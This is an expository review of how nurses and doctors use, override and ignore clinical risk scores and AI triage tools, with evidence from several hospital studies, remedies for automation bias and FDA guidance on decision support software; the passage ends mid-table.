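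Trust can grow without good reason, so more of it isn't always an improvement. Months after the Vienna experiment, Laxar and colleagues asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system that gave reasons and 4 to the one that didn't. Yet both systems' estimates came from the same source, some of the reasons were fictitious, and the physicians had weighted the two systems' advice about equally.

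### How nurses use hand-added ward scores

Early warning scores date from 1997, so hospitals have nearly three decades of experience with scores that nurses can check, because the whole calculation is visible.

Staff often miscalculated the totals of points-based scores. The systematic review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* cites a study by Kolic and colleagues in which staff miscalculated the original NEWS for 18.9% of patients. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* reports that an earlier study, carried out during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, found errors in more than 20% of totals, and that staff often hadn't calculated a total at all. Nurses made many errors even when they only had to copy vital signs from a list onto a chart in a classroom.

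In a simulation described in the same systematic review, only 11% of trained nurses correctly calculated the Modified Early Warning Score, an older relative of NEWS. The training may still have helped, because trained nurses were about twice as likely as untrained ones to measure the patient's breathing rate (53% compared with 25%). A score can prompt nurses to examine the patient properly even if they get the total wrong.

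Error rates also depend on how complicated the score is, which supports Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' case for one-point rules. They argue that weights such as +5 and −3 require more mental arithmetic and may lead to more mistakes under time pressure.

Software can do the addition, but a nurse who no longer adds up the points has less reason to look at each one.

Even with paper charts, the person who sees the individual measurements may not be the one who decides what to do. In *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, researchers watched staff on hospital wards. Health care assistants often took measurements for many patients in a single round, while registered nurses tended to measure only their own patients. One nurse did not know that a patient had a high score.

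Staff do not always respond adequately, even when the total is correct. Kolic and colleagues judged the clinical response inadequate in 25.9% of cases. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of an acute respiratory unit, also found that staff often failed to escalate to more senior or specialist colleagues. Other studies have linked missed or late escalation to higher hospital mortality, but this doesn't prove that the delay caused the deaths. Some patients may already have been receiving the most intensive treatment appropriate for them.

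Workload is one likely reason. NEWS2 can generate more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days in a typical acute hospital, or more than ten a day on a full 30-bed ward.

Nurses also had reasons for not acting. On the wards the researchers observed, some said that abnormal readings were usual for the patient. Staff did not always call again if the readings stayed equally abnormal. Some of these decisions may have been right and others dangerous. According to national guidance, many patients have a raised NEWS2 when they are stable, and nurses should consider their own concern and any change in the score. Counts of missed escalation therefore include both disuse of the score and good judgement.

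A low total can be falsely reassuring. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* cites an estimate that abnormal vital signs accompany 59% of deteriorations, which would leave 41% without that warning. On the respiratory unit, the usual threshold of 5 missed about 15% of the episodes it should have detected. Neither figure measures how often a low total actually misled a nurse.

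Nurses on the observed wards often mentioned patients with low scores who worried them for physical, psychological or social reasons that the score did not cover. One nurse, whose patients rarely reached the threshold, used clinical judgement alongside the score. Rudin hopes for this behavior, but it may come from knowing the patients rather than from reading the chart.

Dutch researchers have turned this kind of concern into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. It includes signs such as changes in breathing, agitation and a lack of progress. Recording worry could help most when the NEWS2 total is low, since a high total already requires a response. The ward observations can't show how often the nurses' worries were justified, so we can't tell from them how many more patients such a checklist would identify or how many false alarms it would add.

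This evidence shows that making a score simple and visible is not enough to ensure that clinicians use it correctly. It does not show that opaque models would do better. The same nurses might have ignored just as many alerts from an opaque model, or more, and they could not have checked its arithmetic.

### A learned score in hospital practice

2HELPS2B is probably the best-documented points-based score that an algorithm learned and hospitals then used. It estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Many of these seizures cause no convulsions, so doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes the score's six items, one for the patient's history of seizures and five for patterns on the EEG.

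Doctors can use the first part of an EEG recording to decide how long to continue monitoring. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes monitoring as laborious and costly, and notes that where resources are limited, long recordings for some patients may restrict access for others. A score that safely shortened some recordings could free machines and staff for other patients.

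Several studies have confirmed that 2HELPS2B predicts seizures, but accurate prediction does not show that patients do better. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that compared 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG with two 20-minute recordings in 364 patients. Continuous monitoring detected more seizure activity, but mortality at six months was similar in both groups. The trial did not test 2HELPS2B, but its result is a reason not to assume that detecting more seizures saves lives.

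An accurate score can help patients on average even if doctors follow it blindly, so better outcomes would not show less misuse. To measure misuse, researchers would have to count how often doctors stopped monitoring because of a low total when other evidence favored continuing, and how often they kept monitoring without good reason despite a low total. They would also need the same counts for an equally accurate opaque model. Studies of how well the score predicts seizures don't provide these counts.

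Anyone can add up the six items, but five of them depend on someone reading the EEG correctly. A nurse could confirm the total without knowing whether the scored patterns were actually on the EEG.

Researchers are exploring a new use for the score. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether it is related to patients' recovery of consciousness and to deaths in hospital, and cautions that any use in predicting recovery needs careful validation. A doctor who treated a high total as a sign that a patient would not wake up before then would be misusing the score, and seeing all six items would do little to prevent it.

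## What happens in live use: scores followed, overridden and ignored

Clinicians vary widely in how much they follow the scores that hospitals give them. Nurses at one Canadian emergency department kept more than nine in ten of the triage levels that a computer assigned. At a Dutch hospital, doctors saw a score that ranked patients' risk of dying better than they did, and changed the treatment plan for one patient in 644. These figures are not enough to tell whether the nurses relied too heavily on the computer or the doctors were too reluctant to change their plans.

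### A recommended triage level at three US emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) examined a tool that recommends an ESI level to the triage nurse. The study compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the northeastern United States during the 180 days before and the 180 days after the tool was introduced.

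According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic analysis of the same data, the tool uses what the nurse already records on arrival, such as age, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these it predicts the patient's risk of needing critical care (defined as dying in hospital or going to intensive care), of needing emergency surgery, and of being admitted. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the risk of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5.

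The model is a random forest. Nurses see the recommended level with a short written explanation based on SHAP values. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study, nurses recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation and then assigned their own level.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Patients given level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
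| Patients given level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients given level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients given level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses gave high priority to a smaller share of patients and still caught more of the critically ill, so the sorting improved. Of every 100 patients who went on to need critical care, about 17 got level 3 or a lower priority, down from 21.

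The biggest shift was from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. Hospitals often send level 4 and 5 patients to a fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed, and this probably explains some of the time saved. Critically ill patients saved the most time, moving to critical care more than two hours sooner.

Chest pain also became more common among the patients whom nurses rated as less urgent. Nurses may have been sorting patients more accurately, since most chest pain is not a heart attack, or they may have relied too heavily on the screen's recommendation to send patients to the fast track, which could cause serious harm. The study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it is unclear which happened.

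### How much of the improvement came from the tool

Comparing the 180 days before the tool was introduced with the 180 days after means comparing different halves of the year. The rollout ran from 19 May 2021 to 4 April 2023. If those are the dates when the first and last departments started, both compared a winter without the tool with a summer with it. The first department's "before" period would also have fallen in the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Taylor and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure, which reduced the improvement in the median stay from 19 minutes to about 16. The departments also started at different times, so no single event can explain a change at all three.

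Such figures can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the tool. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes an emergency department at another hospital that introduced a tool for predicting admissions. The share of patients staying longer than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1%, but it would be unreasonable to blame the tool, because few staff used it and the mix of patients had changed. If the share had fallen by as much, people might well have credited the tool.

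The manufacturer funded Taylor and colleagues' study. A companion paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), lists three team members as affiliated with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a medical testing company. Independent researchers should repeat the study, preferably with random assignment.

Hospitals also have a financial reason to like the tool, whether or not nurses check its advice. Levin and colleagues link it to an extra $15.4 million in revenue, mostly because the departments handled 9.6% more visits. They estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Both estimates assume that the tool made room for the extra patients, but some of them may have been returning to hospitals after the pandemic.

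### Nurses who agreed with the tool did better

Taylor and colleagues also divided the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement generally outperformed the tool alone, while those with low agreement always did worse than it.

A nurse who copied every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the tool, so the high-agreement nurses must have gained their advantage on the patients for whom they overrode it. Their overrides therefore helped on balance. The result doesn't show whether the tool influenced the decisions that matched its recommendations, since the nurses might have chosen the same levels without it.

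The researchers acknowledge that these nurses may have had better clinical judgement and so known when to follow the tool. The tool may also have improved the work of nurses who were willing to follow it. Nurses who happened to see more straightforward cases would both agree with the tool more often and make fewer mistakes.

The comparison also favours agreement with the tool because the researchers judged the nurses by the same outcomes the tool was trained to predict, such as intensive care and death. ESI has a wider purpose than predicting those outcomes. A nurse who chooses level 2 because a kidney stone is causing severe pain may be right to depart from the tool, but the comparison doesn't count that decision as correct if the patient is home by evening.

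So the result does not show that hospitals should push nurses to agree with the tool more often. Pressing nurses to accept everything might raise low-agreement nurses' results to the level of the tool, but it would remove the overrides that made high-agreement nurses better than the tool.

### Why an agreement rate can't measure over-reliance

Suppose three nurses each triage 100 patients with a tool that assigns the right triage level to 90 of them and the wrong level to ten. Each nurse agrees with the tool on 90 patients. When they reject a wrong level, they choose the right one.

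| | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the tool** | **90** | **90** | **90** |
| Accepted the tool's level when it was right (of 90) | 88 | 81 | 81 |
| Accepted the tool's level when it was wrong (of 10) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Final level was right (of 100) | 96 | 82 | 82 |
| Had the right level in mind before seeing the wrong advice (of 10) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Gave up that right level for the tool's wrong one | 2 | 9 | 0 |

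Nurse A is better than the tool, while the other two are worse. A manager who looked only at agreement with the tool could not tell them apart.

Patient outcomes distinguish nurse A from nurses B and C, but they don't distinguish B from C. Nurse B knew the right answer for all ten difficult patients but followed the score instead for nine of them, which is automation bias. Nurse C would have made the same nine mistakes without the software. Warning nurses to be sceptical of the tool might help B, but C needs better clinical training or a better tool.

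To distinguish the three, a hospital needs four pieces of information about each patient:

- the nurse's judgement before seeing the advice
- the advice
- the nurse's final decision
- the outcome

The outcome is the hardest of the four to interpret. A patient's death doesn't prove that the triage level was too low, and a patient who recovers may have recovered because a nurse saw the danger early. Still, the first three show how often the advice changed a nurse's mind, and the fourth gives some idea of whether it should have. Taylor and colleagues had the last three, but no record of what the nurses would have chosen without the recommendation.

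### Canadian nurses overriding the computer

Many Canadian emergency departments use software to apply the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which also runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* describes an early version called eTRIAGE. The nurse chooses the patient's complaint from a standard list, and the software displays a matching template to help assign the level. A nurse who disagrees with the computer's level can override it and explain why. The software follows written guidelines, so its output is much easier to trace than a random forest's.

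A later study at one large hospital examined 229,744 emergency patients. According to Physician's Weekly, nurses changed the computer's triage level for 19,566 of them, or 8.5%, usually to a more urgent one.

The researchers then compared the nurses' and the computer's levels with patients' outcomes in those disputed cases. Patients whom nurses rated 4 or 5 had fewer hospital admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths than patients whom the computer rated 4 or 5. Patients whom nurses rated 1 or 2 had these outcomes at least as often as those whom the computer rated 1 or 2. The nurses' changes therefore seem to have made triage safer, mostly by correcting levels that were not urgent enough.

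Part of this agreement between level and outcome may be circular, because doctors who see "level 2" on a patient's record may be more willing to call intensive care. This concern applies less to deaths, since assigning an urgent level should, if anything, make them less likely.

The study can't show over-reliance, because it would occur in the 210,178 cases where nurses left the triage level unchanged. If nurses had accepted a wrong level against their own judgement in only 2% of those cases, they would have made about 4,200 errors that wouldn't appear in a record of overrides.

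Nurses could influence the computer's level without overriding it, so a low override rate doesn't mean they deferred to it. They chose the complaint and entered the findings, so the level reflected some of their judgement. A nurse who thought the level was wrong could also pick a different complaint, which would change the result without counting as an override. The early eTRIAGE study suggests how much these choices matter. Nurses overrode only about 10% of levels, but when two nurses used the software separately, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rising to 0.65 after more training.

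Niagara Health's *Triage and eCTAS*, a set of instructions for hospitals in Ontario, tells nurses to complete and sign the triage form but leave the patient's urgency level blank. The software then calculates a level, and a nurse who wants to change it must give a reason. The hospital therefore records every override but not the level each nurse had in mind before the software calculated one, so that initial judgment is hard to recover.

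### A more accurate score that changed one treatment plan

The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, the Netherlands, came much closer to collecting all four pieces of information. It tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score from 0 to 100 that uses a patient's age, sex and routine laboratory results to estimate their risk of dying within 31 days.

van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*, set out the procedure. A doctor examined the patient as usual and then answered questions for the research team. Would the doctor be surprised if this patient died within 31 days? How worried was the doctor, from 1 to 10, and how ill did the patient seem? For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the team then showed the doctor the score, next to the average risk for people of the same age and sex. The doctor said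 whether the score was higher or lower than expected, and whether it was a reason to change the treatment plan.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on 1,303 patients, of whom 90 died within 31 days. The score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' answers. It did somewhat worse in live use than in earlier tests at three other hospitals, where its AUC was 0.88 to 0.98.

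Doctors saw the score for 644 patients. It was higher than they expected in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%, so it differed from their expectations about half the time. They changed one treatment plan. Allowing for chance, the true rate of such changes is probably below 1%. Admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar with and without the score, and 45 patients died in each group.

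These doctors clearly did not defer to the score. Whether this was disuse is less clear, because a patient's risk of death does not determine what a doctor should do. Suppose a doctor has already decided to admit a patient and expects a 5% risk of death. A predicted risk of 12% may be new information, but the patient still needs a bed and perhaps the same antibiotics. Almost two thirds of the patients in the trial were admitted anyway.

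The score may also have changed the doctors' opinions, but not enough to justify a different treatment plan. The pathologists who moved towards an AI's estimate in the earlier experiment were revising a number, which can change by a small amount. The Maastricht protocol asked doctors how worried they were before they saw the score but not afterwards, so it did not record smaller shifts in opinion.

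The trial's design probably made doctors less likely to change their plans, because they saw the score only after forming a plan and a researcher was there to ask whether they wanted to abandon it. The trial also took place in a single hospital and was too small to detect most effects on patients' health. In a subgroup who rated the score's added value, the median rating was only 2.

The trial also gives reason for caution about choosing scores by their AUC. NEWS and two intensive care scores, APACHE II and SOFA, predicted death within a month less accurately than RISKINDEX, with AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.75, though this is a harsh test of a score meant to spot immediate danger. But a NEWS total triggers a set response, whereas RISKINDEX came with no instructions, and its extra accuracy had no visible effect on care.

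### A language-model aid that doctors used less each week

Nurses at Taylor's three hospitals saw a recommendation for each patient as part of their normal work. Doctors may stop using a tool when consulting it is optional.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early-stage pilot of SHAKED, a system that combines several large language models, in the emergency department of a specialist hospital. The pilot was meant to find out how the system behaves in real care before any large trial. According to Nature Medicine's summary, the hospital introduced the system safely, but doctors' use of it fell steadily over four weeks.

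Yesil (2026) blames exhaustion in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, a commentary probably about the same pilot. Tired doctors may well skip an extra step towards the end of a shift. But that fatigue should wear off by the next shift, so it doesn't easily explain a decline that continues from week to week. Doctors may have tried the system out of curiosity and then lost interest, or learned that it seldom gave them useful information.

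The fall in use was disuse if the advice was good and doctors were too busy to open it, but it reflected better judgement if they had learned which patients the system could help with and consulted it only for those. Researchers can't tell which happened from usage counts alone. They also need a record of what the system would have advised when doctors didn't consult it.

Falling use also limits over-reliance, because doctors can't follow advice they haven't read. If a pilot was safe but few doctors used the system, that is weak evidence that it would be safe with heavy use.

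Hospitals can avoid ignored scores by taking the decision to call for help away from the person at the bedside. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who attend patients in sudden decline. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, though this was an association and deaths may have fallen for other reasons. The result fits the contrast with Maastricht, because this score triggered an action without anyone having to be persuaded to take it. The team can still judge what the patient needs when it arrives.

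### Adding nurses' predictions to a model's

If nurses have information that a model lacks, adding their judgement to the model's predictions should improve accuracy. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this at six Mount Sinai hospitals in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*. At the end of triage, 574 nurses recorded a yes-or-no prediction of whether each patient would be admitted. The researchers compared these predictions for 46,912 visits with those of an opaque model trained on earlier patients.

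The admission predictions were meant for planning beds. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* explains that knowing hours earlier who will need a bed could shorten patients' wait for one.

| | Accuracy | Share of admissions predicted | Predicted admissions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, cut-off at 30% risk | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
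| Model, cut-off at 50% risk | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |
| Model at 50%, with the nurse's vote added | 86.2% | – | – |

With a 30% cut-off, the model did better than the nurses on all three measures. Adding the nurses' votes to the model's predictions at 50% slightly lowered accuracy, and Nover and colleagues conclude that the nurses contributed nothing extra.

That conclusion goes too far, because the model already used the nurses' judgment. Its inputs included the nurse's triage notes and assigned ESI level, which was one of its three strongest individual predictors. The vote added a further opinion from a nurse whose assessment the model had already used. A fairer test of what nurses add would be to remove their ESI levels and notes from the model and measure how much worse it performs.

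Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Only 19.4% of the patients were admitted, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would be right 80.6% of the time, almost as often as the nurses were. The most accurate version of the model missed more than half of the admissions.

The nurses made their predictions without relying on the model's, so the study could not measure automation bias. It does show that a hospital can collect nurses' independent judgements on a large scale. They recorded one for 87% of the visits in the study period by answering one extra question each time. If the hospital had then shown them the model's prediction and asked again, it would have had the information the Canadian and US triage studies lacked.

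A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which a simple scoring tool predicted admissions better than nurses did overall, but nurses did better than the tool when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain. The Mount Sinai vote did not test that idea because it counted every answer equally, however sure the nurse was.

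## Ways to reduce misuse: timing, withheld advice, training, testing and regulation

The nurses at Mount Sinai recorded their own predictions by answering one extra question per patient. A hospital could ask a similar question before showing the score, so that nurses have their own prediction to compare it with.

### Asking for a judgement first

A judgement-first design hides the score until the clinician has recorded their own judgement. A triage nurse would choose an ESI level, see the software's level, and then keep or change their original choice.

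Much of the interest in this approach goes back to Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, these designs help but make a system less convenient. Explanations alone often fail because people take a mental shortcut instead of analysing them.

Some evidence from clinicians supports having them make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the dermatology experiment, primary care physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. But judging first gives only partial protection. The pathologists had estimated every image on their own two weeks earlier, and they still moved towards the AI's figure when it was worse than theirs.

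The opposite risk is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it. *Co-Defining Transparency* cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which rejecting correct advice was a more common and more serious problem than accepting wrong advice. In Maastricht, doctors formed a plan before seeing a score that ranked risk better than they did, and they changed one plan in 644 after seeing it. If a score is more accurate than the staff, a design that makes them keep their first answers could lower accuracy.

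Asking nurses for their own urgency level before the software calculates one would add little time at the triage desk. If the question takes ten seconds and a department sees 200 patients a day, it uses about 33 minutes of nursing time a day. Niagara Health tells nurses to leave the urgency level blank until the software has calculated one, so asking them to fill it in first would be a small change. On a ward, nurses could note how worried they are before adding up the NEWS2 points.

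Alerts are harder to fit into this design, because a nurse often wouldn't think about the patient without one. The software could prompt the nurse to examine the patient before it shows the predicted risk, but the nurse would guess the reason for the prompt.

Having staff record their own judgement before they see the score does not ensure that they examine the basis of the score. A nurse can enter level 3, see that the software assigned level 2, and accept level 2 without reading why.

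### Withholding advice when the model is unsure

In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that medical AI should refer doubtful cases to an expert instead of classifying them, which researchers call selective prediction. In Gitau's example, a model gives a bone marrow cell a 52% chance of being one type and a 48% chance of being another. The model will usually report only the first type.

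Researchers have mostly tested withholding advice by simulation on existing records. They take the model's predictions and clinicians' unaided decisions for the same patients, then calculate how accurate the results would be if the model handled some patients and the clinicians handled the rest. An emergency department could do the same with old triage records, using the nurse's own triage level wherever the software would have withheld its prediction. This assumes that a nurse who knows the software has withheld a prediction makes the same decisions as a nurse who has no software.

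*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, or any combination of these. They judged three patients without AI and then six with a model that rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. For three of those six, at least one rating was likely to mislead. One randomly chosen group saw every rating, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the ratings likely to mislead.

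The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which ratings to withhold. They withheld all the wrong ratings and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real system would have to estimate which of its ratings were wrong, so the experiment shows how clinicians react when withholding works almost perfectly. The table covers only the conditions for which the model's rating was likely to mislead.

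| | No AI | Misleading rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treating, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the model gave no answer.

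Jabbour and colleagues conclude that selective prediction increases missed cases, but it does so only compared with having no AI. Clinicians who saw the misleading ratings missed just as many cases. A hospital that already uses such a model would therefore probably benefit from withholding its doubtful ratings, because unnecessary treatment would fall and missed treatment would stay about the same.

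The comparison with no AI is also the weaker one, because every clinician judged the unaided patients first. Fatigue could explain some of the increase in missed treatments, but only if it caused missed treatments without causing unnecessary ones.

### Why silence reassures

A breathless patient might have both heart failure and pneumonia. If the model gives heart failure a high rating and COPD a low one but defers on pneumonia, the clinician has an explanation for the breathlessness and a treatment to start. Pneumonia comes to mind less easily because it has no rating, and people tend to judge a possibility as less likely when it is harder to bring to mind.

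Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may have read the missing rating as the absence of a diagnosis, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

Clinicians may also learn from ordinary alerts to treat the absence of an alert as reassuring, because most unflagged patients stay well. This is reasonable when the score is low, but it is a mistake when the software has withheld the score, because it does so for patients whose risk is hard to predict.

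Some clinicians may have held back treatment because they felt unsure rather than reassured. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI).

Familiarity with decision support tools may help. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and the second group was also older and included more physicians.

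A ward display should distinguish "low risk" from "no reliable score", and the second message should specify what is needed, such as a full set of observations. Epic's newer sepsis model should show a message like this in the first hour, before a blood count is available. On a paper NEWS2 chart, the empty box already shows that the total is incomplete. Responding to these messages gives staff extra work on the patients who are hardest to assess.

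### Showing how sure the model is

A less drastic option is to show the model's confidence next to its advice. This helps only if the confidence is well calibrated, and Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

Two kinds of uncertainty in a triage score are easy to confuse. A 27% risk describes uncertainty about whether the patient will deteriorate. To decide how far to trust that estimate, the nurse would also need to know whether it rests on 4,000 similar patients or on 12, but the percentage doesn't show this.

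There is little evidence that showing a model's confidence prevents misuse. In the dermatology experiment, lay people's accuracy fell when the model's prediction was wrong, even though everyone saw its stated confidence. Accuracy might have fallen further without the confidence figure, but the experiment had no group without it for comparison.

Ethical Psychology (2026), a blog summarising a review of automation bias, lists possible remedies including confidence levels, less prominent advice, and information instead of recommendations. The Ohio State experiment offers some support for the last of these. Highlighting relevant data did less harm than displaying a prediction, though it also helped less.

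### Training, and practice on the score's mistakes

Teaching staff about AI's faults does not ensure that they will notice one. The physicians in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate AI output critically, but planted errors still misled them.

A short briefing may not even change people's opinions. *Co-Defining Transparency* reports that, at Geneva University Hospitals, a panel of staff, patients and students was briefed for up to 20 minutes on opaque models and the limits of explanations. The briefing did not substantially change how much transparency the panel wanted before accepting an AI tool.

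Practice on real mistakes might teach nurses when a score can be wrong, which a general warning does not. A trainer could collect past cases in which the score was misleading, such as a patient in severe pain with a NEWS2 total of 1, one scored on the wrong oxygen scale, and one flagged for sepsis whose failing kidneys made the usual fluids dangerous. The trainer would mix these with cases in which the score was right and have nurses commit to a decision before learning what happened.

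The support for this is indirect because none of it comes from a course of this kind. Jabbour and colleagues cite research in which people learned from experience how far to trust an AI's confidence, and in their own study, more experienced clinicians coped better when ratings were withheld.

If the score is wrong in half the practice cases used in training but only one in 20 real ones, nurses may learn to ignore it. A good course would tell nurses the true error rate and mark them down for rejecting correct scores as well as for accepting wrong ones.

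Points-based scores plausibly have an advantage in training. A trainer can use the NEWS2 chart to explain that the score missed a patient in pain because it doesn't include pain. With an opaque model, the trainer can show that it failed but often can't explain why, which makes it harder for nurses to recognise similar patients.

Staff also need practice without the software. *Co-Defining Transparency* cites evidence that endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. Giving 200 nurses an hour of practice a year would take 200 hours of nursing time, and new staff would need the practice when they arrive.

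### Testing nurses and software together

Developers usually test a model on records, which measures the model's accuracy but not the accuracy of nurses using it. Since 2020, the Ohio State team behind the experiment with nursing students has been developing an alternative called Joint Activity Testing. According to Ohio State University, the tests must measure how people and AI perform together and include cases in which the AI performs well, moderately well and badly. Most of the team's projects have used 20 to 30 participants, which many hospitals could recruit from their own staff.

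A hospital that wanted to test a tool for recommending ESI levels could proceed like this:

1. Experienced nurses and doctors choose 30 past patients and agree on the right level for each, using only what staff knew on arrival. The tool should have been right about ten of them, one level out for ten, and badly wrong for ten. The errors should run in both directions.
2. Twenty-four triage nurses assess all 30 patients, 15 with the tool and 15 without. Half the nurses get the tool for the first 15 patients and half for the other 15, so that every patient is assessed both ways.
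3. When the tool is on, nurses record a level before seeing its recommendation and again afterwards. If the hospital plans to show the recommendation immediately, it should test that version too, because asking first may change the result.
4. The hospital compares results separately for each group of patients, then weights them by how often the tool does well or badly in practice.

At two minutes per patient, this takes each nurse about an hour. Here are some invented results.

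| Tool's recommendation | Share of real patients | Nurses right without the tool | Nurses right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| One level out | 7% | 65% | 64% |
| Badly wrong | 3% | 60% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 85%. For every 10,000 patients, nurses get 1,170 more right when the tool is right, 7 fewer when it is one level off, and 90 fewer when it is badly wrong. The hospital would then need to check those 90 cases. The tool is probably worth having if most of them are minor injuries rated too urgent, but it needs fixing first if most are heart attacks sent to the waiting room.

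Each of those percentages would come from 120 assessments, enough to detect a fall of 30 percentage points but not one of five. The tool also fails more often in the test than in real use, and the nurses know that someone is watching. The hospital would have to repeat the test after a major software update.

The same procedure could fill the gap in the evidence on simple scores. One group of nurses would see a NEWS2 total with the points that make it up, and another would see only the total. If the first group rejected more of the misleading totals and no more of the sound ones, showing the points would be justified. The hospital could also record how often nurses opened the breakdown or repeated a measurement, to see whether they review the basis for a score when they can.

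### The US rule on advice that professionals can check

US law makes the ability to check software's advice part of a legal test. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
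- It supports professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that fails any of them, and may require clearance or approval before a company sells it.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how to meet the fourth criterion. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of testing. The software should also flag problems such as missing values for each patient.

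None of this requires an interpretable model. The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might summarise. In one of its examples, a mammography tool fails partly because professionals can't see which variables most influenced its recommendations. An opaque model with a list of influential findings might therefore pass, at least for non-urgent decisions. When the optometrists saw a list like that, they agreed with wrong advice more often than when they saw only the recommendation.

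According to the FDA guidance, automation bias causes errors of both commission and omission, and it increases when people must act urgently because they have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, no matter how clear its explanations are. The FDA's examples are a sepsis alarm and an alert for deterioration based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings.

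Urgency therefore matters more than format for many triage scores. Software that adds up a NEWS2 total and calls for an emergency response would probably fail the fourth criterion, even though a nurse could check the sum in a minute.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. The criticism is fair, and later evidence on time pressure is mixed. Under a countdown, the pathologists relied on the AI somewhat more but did not abandon correct answers more often. Still, the FDA's rule depends only on the weaker assumption that people in a hurry are unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation.

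### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and on 29 January it reissued the new version with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did not ask for public comment on the replacement, which is unusual for changes of this size.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
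| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | Sometimes exempt in practice |
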